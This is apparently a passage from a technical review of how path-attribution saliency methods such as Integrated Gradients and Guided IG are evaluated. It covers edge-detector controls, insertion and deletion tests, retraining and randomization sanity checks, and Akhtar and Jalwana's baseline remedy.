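
The information curves measure how much information has been restored, whereas insertion counts pixels. A ranking that starts with finely detailed areas restores a lot of information early, which may be why Guided IG does worse on the information curves. In the original paper, Guided IG improved the softmax information curve on every ImageNet network, but with an average of black and white baselines.

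The retest also compared the maps for each photograph before and after JPEG compression. Guided IG's maps changed the most, with a mean squared change about six times IG's if the published figures use natural logarithms. Guided IG's maps also looked different on a graphics card than on an ordinary processor. This is consistent with the sudden jumps that its greedy rule can produce when two pixels are nearly tied.

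### An edge detector as a control

As a control, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested an edge detector that uses no network and scores each pixel by the average absolute difference between its brightness and that of its eight neighbours. The first three columns of the table show localization, and the last two show the area under the softmax information curve.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina scans | Information curve, ImageNet | Information curve, Open Images |
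|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.606 | 0.643 | 0.371 | 0.537 |
| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.505 | 0.801 | 0.431 | 0.595 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 | 0.499 | 0.694 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.516 | 0.634 |

On Open Images, the edge detector localizes better than IG and scores within 0.024 of Guided IG. On retina scans, it beats unanchored Guided IG. On the information curve, which does run the network, the edge detector ranks last in every test.

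A map of outlines can score above chance on localization. Suppose edges cover 30% of the object's pixels and 10% of the background's, as they might in a photograph with the subject in focus and the background blurred. A map that gives every edge pixel 1 and every other pixel 0 ranks a random object pixel above a random background pixel 27% of the time and ties them 66% of the time. Counting ties as half gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.60, close to the edge detector's actual scores on photographs.

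Guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the class being explained, is a more extreme case. It changes the backward pass so that negative gradients become zero at each ReLU. In the ResNet-50 tests by Kavak and Wachinger, its highest-scored pixel fell on the object in 84% of images, and 82% of its 1,000 highest-scored pixels were on the object. Guided IG averaged 82% and 80% on these measures over both networks. Yet guided backpropagation's faithfulness correlation was zero to three decimal places. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, had the best localization in the benchmark and also a faithfulness correlation of about zero.

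Localization scores can also penalize a faithful map. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that the evidence a classifier uses need not lie inside the annotated region. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores lower as a result.

Edge tracing can't fully explain Guided IG's better localization. On ResNet-50, Guided IG improved localization but also made the maps for different classes more alike, as extra outlines would. On the transformer, it improved localization while making the maps more distinct. A direct check would measure localization using only the part of Guided IG's map that the photograph's edge map doesn't predict.

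### Insertion and deletion can prefer opposite paths

Insertion and deletion use the network, but they depend only on the order of the scores, and an order that does well on one test may not do well on the other. For example, if $F = x_1x_2 + 0.3x_3$, with all three pixels at 1 and removed pixels set to 0, the straight line gives attributions of (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), while a path that moves $x_1$ before $x_2$ gives (0, 1, 0.3).

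| Attributions | Outputs during insertion | Average | Outputs during deletion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) | 0, 1, 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.3, 0.3, 0 | 0.20 |
| (0, 1, 0.3) | 0, 0.3, 1.3 | 0.53 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.10 |

Giving one pixel all the credit for the pair improves deletion and harms insertion, because removing either pixel destroys the pair's effect but restoring it takes both. Guided IG tends to move shared credit to one feature, and Kavak and Wachinger found that it improved deletion and harmed insertion in five of their six settings. The example may explain this result, but not why Guided IG improved insertion in other retests.

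Measures that use the size of the scores also favor certain kinds of map. Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Yeh and colleagues that the map with the lowest infidelity is a smoothed gradient, whose exact form depends on the changes being tested. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), if the test removes one pixel at a time, the scores with the lowest infidelity are (1, 1), because removing either pixel lowers the output by 1. No path method with a black baseline can give these scores, since its scores must sum to 1.

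### What fills the gap

Each removal test must replace the missing pixels with something. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes standard versions in which insertion starts from a blurred photograph and deletion sets pixels to zero. The two tests therefore define a missing pixel differently, with insertion's version resembling Blur IG's baseline and deletion's resembling IG's.

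Deletion scores depend strongly on the fill, and there may be no ideal one. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) measured how well different fills remove information by how far the logits fell. The fills that removed the most information also moved images away from the network's training data fastest. A fall in the output may then mean that the network has lost important evidence, or just that it responds unpredictably to unfamiliar images.

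Insertion scores depend much less on the fill, but the reason does not make them more trustworthy. According to *Back to the Baseline*, the starting image is already unlike the training data, so the test favours whichever method makes the image resemble that data again in the fewest steps. A map could therefore score well just by restoring a recognizable outline early.

Insertion and deletion also don't check whether an altered image gets its score through the same internal pathway as the original photograph. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimized maps directly for insertion and then examined the network's internal computation. It reports that even all-black inputs can produce high confidence.

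Reviews of the measures are also discouraging. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that insertion, deletion and two other removal tests rank methods differently, and it cites a clearly incorrect map called Fake-CAM that can outperform leading methods on existing measures. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one measure often ranked last on another. A path that scores better on one of these measures has met that measure's definition of importance, but it may score worse on another.

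### Retraining the network

Retraining tests try to remove the effect of unnatural images. Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), in which researchers remove the highest-scored pixels from the images, train a new network on what is left and measure its accuracy. They compare the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random pixels. Because the new network has trained on images with gaps, its accuracy does not fall merely because the gaps are unfamiliar. A companion test, KAR (keep and retrain), keeps only the highest-scored pixels.

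Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness, but comparing four methods at five levels of removal takes 20 rounds of training. It also tests a different network from the one the attributions explain. Suppose a bird's beak and its feet both identify the species, and the original network uses only the beak. A faithful map highlights the beak, but once the beak is gone, the new network can learn to use the feet and lose no accuracy, so the faithful map would fail the test.

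### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether an attribution map depends on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. In both tests, the map should differ clearly from the map for a properly trained network.

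Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, and guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. IG had mixed results. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception-v3 were randomized. The absolute values of the scores stayed similar to the originals, but the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. For handwritten digits, IG's maps still showed the digit when the network had been trained on shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a genuine explanation.

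Later accounts of this result conflict. Sarpong and Commey list IG as passing both tests, while *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) treats it as failing on images. Both descriptions are defensible, since IG passes when the scores keep their signs and fails when only their absolute values are used, as in many heat maps.

The outline remains visible because IG with a black baseline multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its brightness. If random weights produce average gradients of about the same size everywhere, a pixel with brightness 0.9 still gets a score about nine times as large as one with brightness 0.1. The map therefore shows a speckled copy of the photograph. The 2021 paper examines this multiplier and argues that IG does not necessarily act as an edge detector.

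Changing the path doesn't necessarily remove the copy. On a Guided IG path, each pixel still changes by the same total amount as in IG, so bright pixels can build up larger scores than dark ones. Blur IG replaces the brightness with a map of the photograph's edges, so a network with random weights could still produce a neat outline. AGI changes every pixel by the same amount at each step, which may be why its map changed substantially in its paper's randomization tests, though those tests covered only one example image.

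Guided IG's published evaluation includes the edge detector but no randomization test. Kavak and Wachinger's benchmark measures class sensitivity, a related check that leaves the network intact. A randomization test of Guided IG would show whether its cleaner maps lose their structure when the network's weights are randomized. Passing is only a minimum requirement, however. A method that used the weights to shuffle its scores at random would pass, because its maps would change completely with every new network, but those maps would be useless.

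### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can also build a case where they already know what the network uses. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure for text classifiers in which Bastings and colleagues insert certain words as shortcuts into the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on them, and check whether the attribution method ranks those words near the top. Unlike human annotation, this tests the attribution against what the model uses rather than what people consider relevant. For images, the shortcut could be a small mark that appears only in pictures of one class.

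Planted shortcuts can show whether a method finds the right feature, but they can't show how to divide credit between features that work together. Artificial data can't either, unless someone first chooses a rule for dividing it. On XAI-BENCH, where Guided IG did slightly worse than IG, one of the reference answers was the Shapley value. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the Shapley value and IG both give (1/2, 1/2), so a path that gives all the credit to one feature scores worse against that reference by definition.

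### When a path crosses regions with different weights

In *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, Akhtar and Jalwana (2023) argue that a path integral can give a counter-intuitive answer even when the calculation is exact. In each region where a ReLU network's gradient is fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Akhtar and Jalwana want an attribution to reflect the weights of the region that contains the input, but with a distant baseline, it also includes weights from the other regions the path crosses.

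Their example uses two features, with weights (1, 4) when both features are at most 1 and (4, 1) when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, the printed IG scores are (3.5, 6.5) for the input (1.5, 1.5) and (20, 19) for (4, 4). These don't match the integral, which gives (3, 4.5) and (13, 7) and leaves out a jump of 1 where the regions meet. The example's point still holds, because in both sets of scores the second feature scores higher than the first for (1.5, 1.5) and lower for (4, 4), although both inputs lie in the same region.

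A ReLU network's output can't jump, but the continuous function $F = \min(x_1 + 4x_2,\; 4x_1 + 1)$ behaves similarly. The local weights are (4, 0) at both (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), yet IG gives (3, 4) for the first input and (13, 4) for the second. Whether the first answer is wrong is debatable. Setting $x_2$ to 0 at (1.5, 1.5) lowers the output from 7 to 1.5, so the second feature clearly matters if we ask what happens without it. The local weight of 0 describes only the effect of tiny changes in $x_2$.

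Akhtar and Jalwana want attribution scores to satisfy weak dependence, which means that the scores depend on the input only through the region that contains it. They cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that no method can satisfy both weak dependence and completeness for every piecewise linear function. They show that path attribution satisfies both if the baseline lies in the same region as the input. In their example, a baseline of (3, 3) gives scores of (−6, −1.5) for the first input and (4, 1) for the second, both in the ratio of the weights.

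This condition makes the choice of path irrelevant, because the gradient is constant within one region and every path that stays inside it gives feature $i$ the same score, its weight times $x_i - x'_i$. The condition also brings back the saturation problem that IG was meant to solve. In the one-feature ReLU example, the input 2 lies in a region where the weight is 0, so a baseline in the same region gives the feature a score of 0.

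### Akhtar and Jalwana's remedy

Finding a baseline in exactly the same region would be difficult, so the method looks for one that the network treats in nearly the same way:

1. Blur the photograph to get a first baseline.
2. Adjust its pixels with signed gradient steps until its logits are close to the photograph's, keeping every pixel at least a distance $\delta$ from its value in the photograph.
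3. Follow a straight line from this baseline to the photograph. At each sampled point, count a pixel's gradient only if its path-weighted value has the same sign as the gradient at the photograph and is smaller in size.
4. Average the gradients that pass this check, multiply by the pixel's distance from the baseline, and repeat with other baselines.

The minimum distance ensures that black pixels can receive credit. But two images with similar logits can still lie in different regions, because many regions can produce similar outputs. If the logits match exactly, completeness makes the attributions sum to zero, so they no longer account for the high score of the predicted class. Discarding gradients also breaks completeness, although the paper argues that the straight line preserves IG's properties. In the ReLU example, the gradient at the input is zero, so no gradient on the path can be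 smaller and none passes the check.

Akhtar and Jalwana tested the method on 2,500 ImageNet photographs with 150 steps for each method. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.371 | 0.504 | 0.253 |
| IG, Gaussian noise | 0.300 | 0.413 | 0.161 |
| IG, photograph's average pixel value | 0.465 | 0.549 | 0.339 |
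| AGI | 0.400 | 0.455 | 0.242 |
| Gradient check, IG's baseline | 0.381 | 0.511 | 0.255 |
| Full method | 0.531 | 0.623 | 0.402 |

The full method does much better than IG, but the gradient check contributes little without the new baseline. With IG's own baseline, the check achieves at most about 6% of the full method's gain over IG on any of the three networks. Simply using the photograph's average pixel value as the baseline gives 38% to 59% of that gain. As in the wafer tests of IG2, most of the improvement on these measures comes from the baseline.

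Akhtar and Jalwana gave AGI the same number of steps as IG and removed the thresholding that AGI applies to its scores after integration. AGI then beat IG only on ResNet-50. Its much larger lead in its own paper may therefore come partly from thresholding or extra computation, although that paper measured insertion and deletion separately.

The noise baseline did worse than black on all three networks. Kavak and Wachinger found the reverse: noise improved both insertion and deletion on average. Both experiments used ResNet-50, but they differed in other ways, including the images and the version of the noise. So even the ranking of baselines can change with the details of the test, and paths usually differ by less than baselines do.

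### Whether sharper maps help people

A cleaner map might still be worth having if it helped people notice a model's mistakes. Sarpong and Commey describe three levels of evaluation: automatic measures, simplified tasks for non-experts, and real tasks for experts in the field. They report that most studies use only automatic measures, and that tests on real tasks are rare, although they often matter most for decisions.

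Kapishnikov and colleagues, Kavak and Wachinger, *Strengthening Interpretability*, and Akhtar and Jalwana all compare methods using automatic measures. Some of these comparisons rely on objects that people have marked, but people did not use the maps to judge a model in any of them, so they give no direct evidence that people make better decisions with Guided IG than with IG. The study in which people found the tangent part of a map more structured examined how digit maps looked, not whether viewers understood the network.

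Sharper maps could even mislead. The digit maps from networks trained on shuffled labels looked plausible because the digit was visible, and a method that draws the digit more crisply might make such a map more convincing. To test whether sharper maps are informative, researchers could train some classifiers to rely on a planted mark and others to ignore it, then show each group of participants IG maps, Guided IG maps or plain edge maps and ask which classifiers use the mark. If the Guided IG group answered correctly more often than the IG group, participants would be learning something about the model from the sharper maps.
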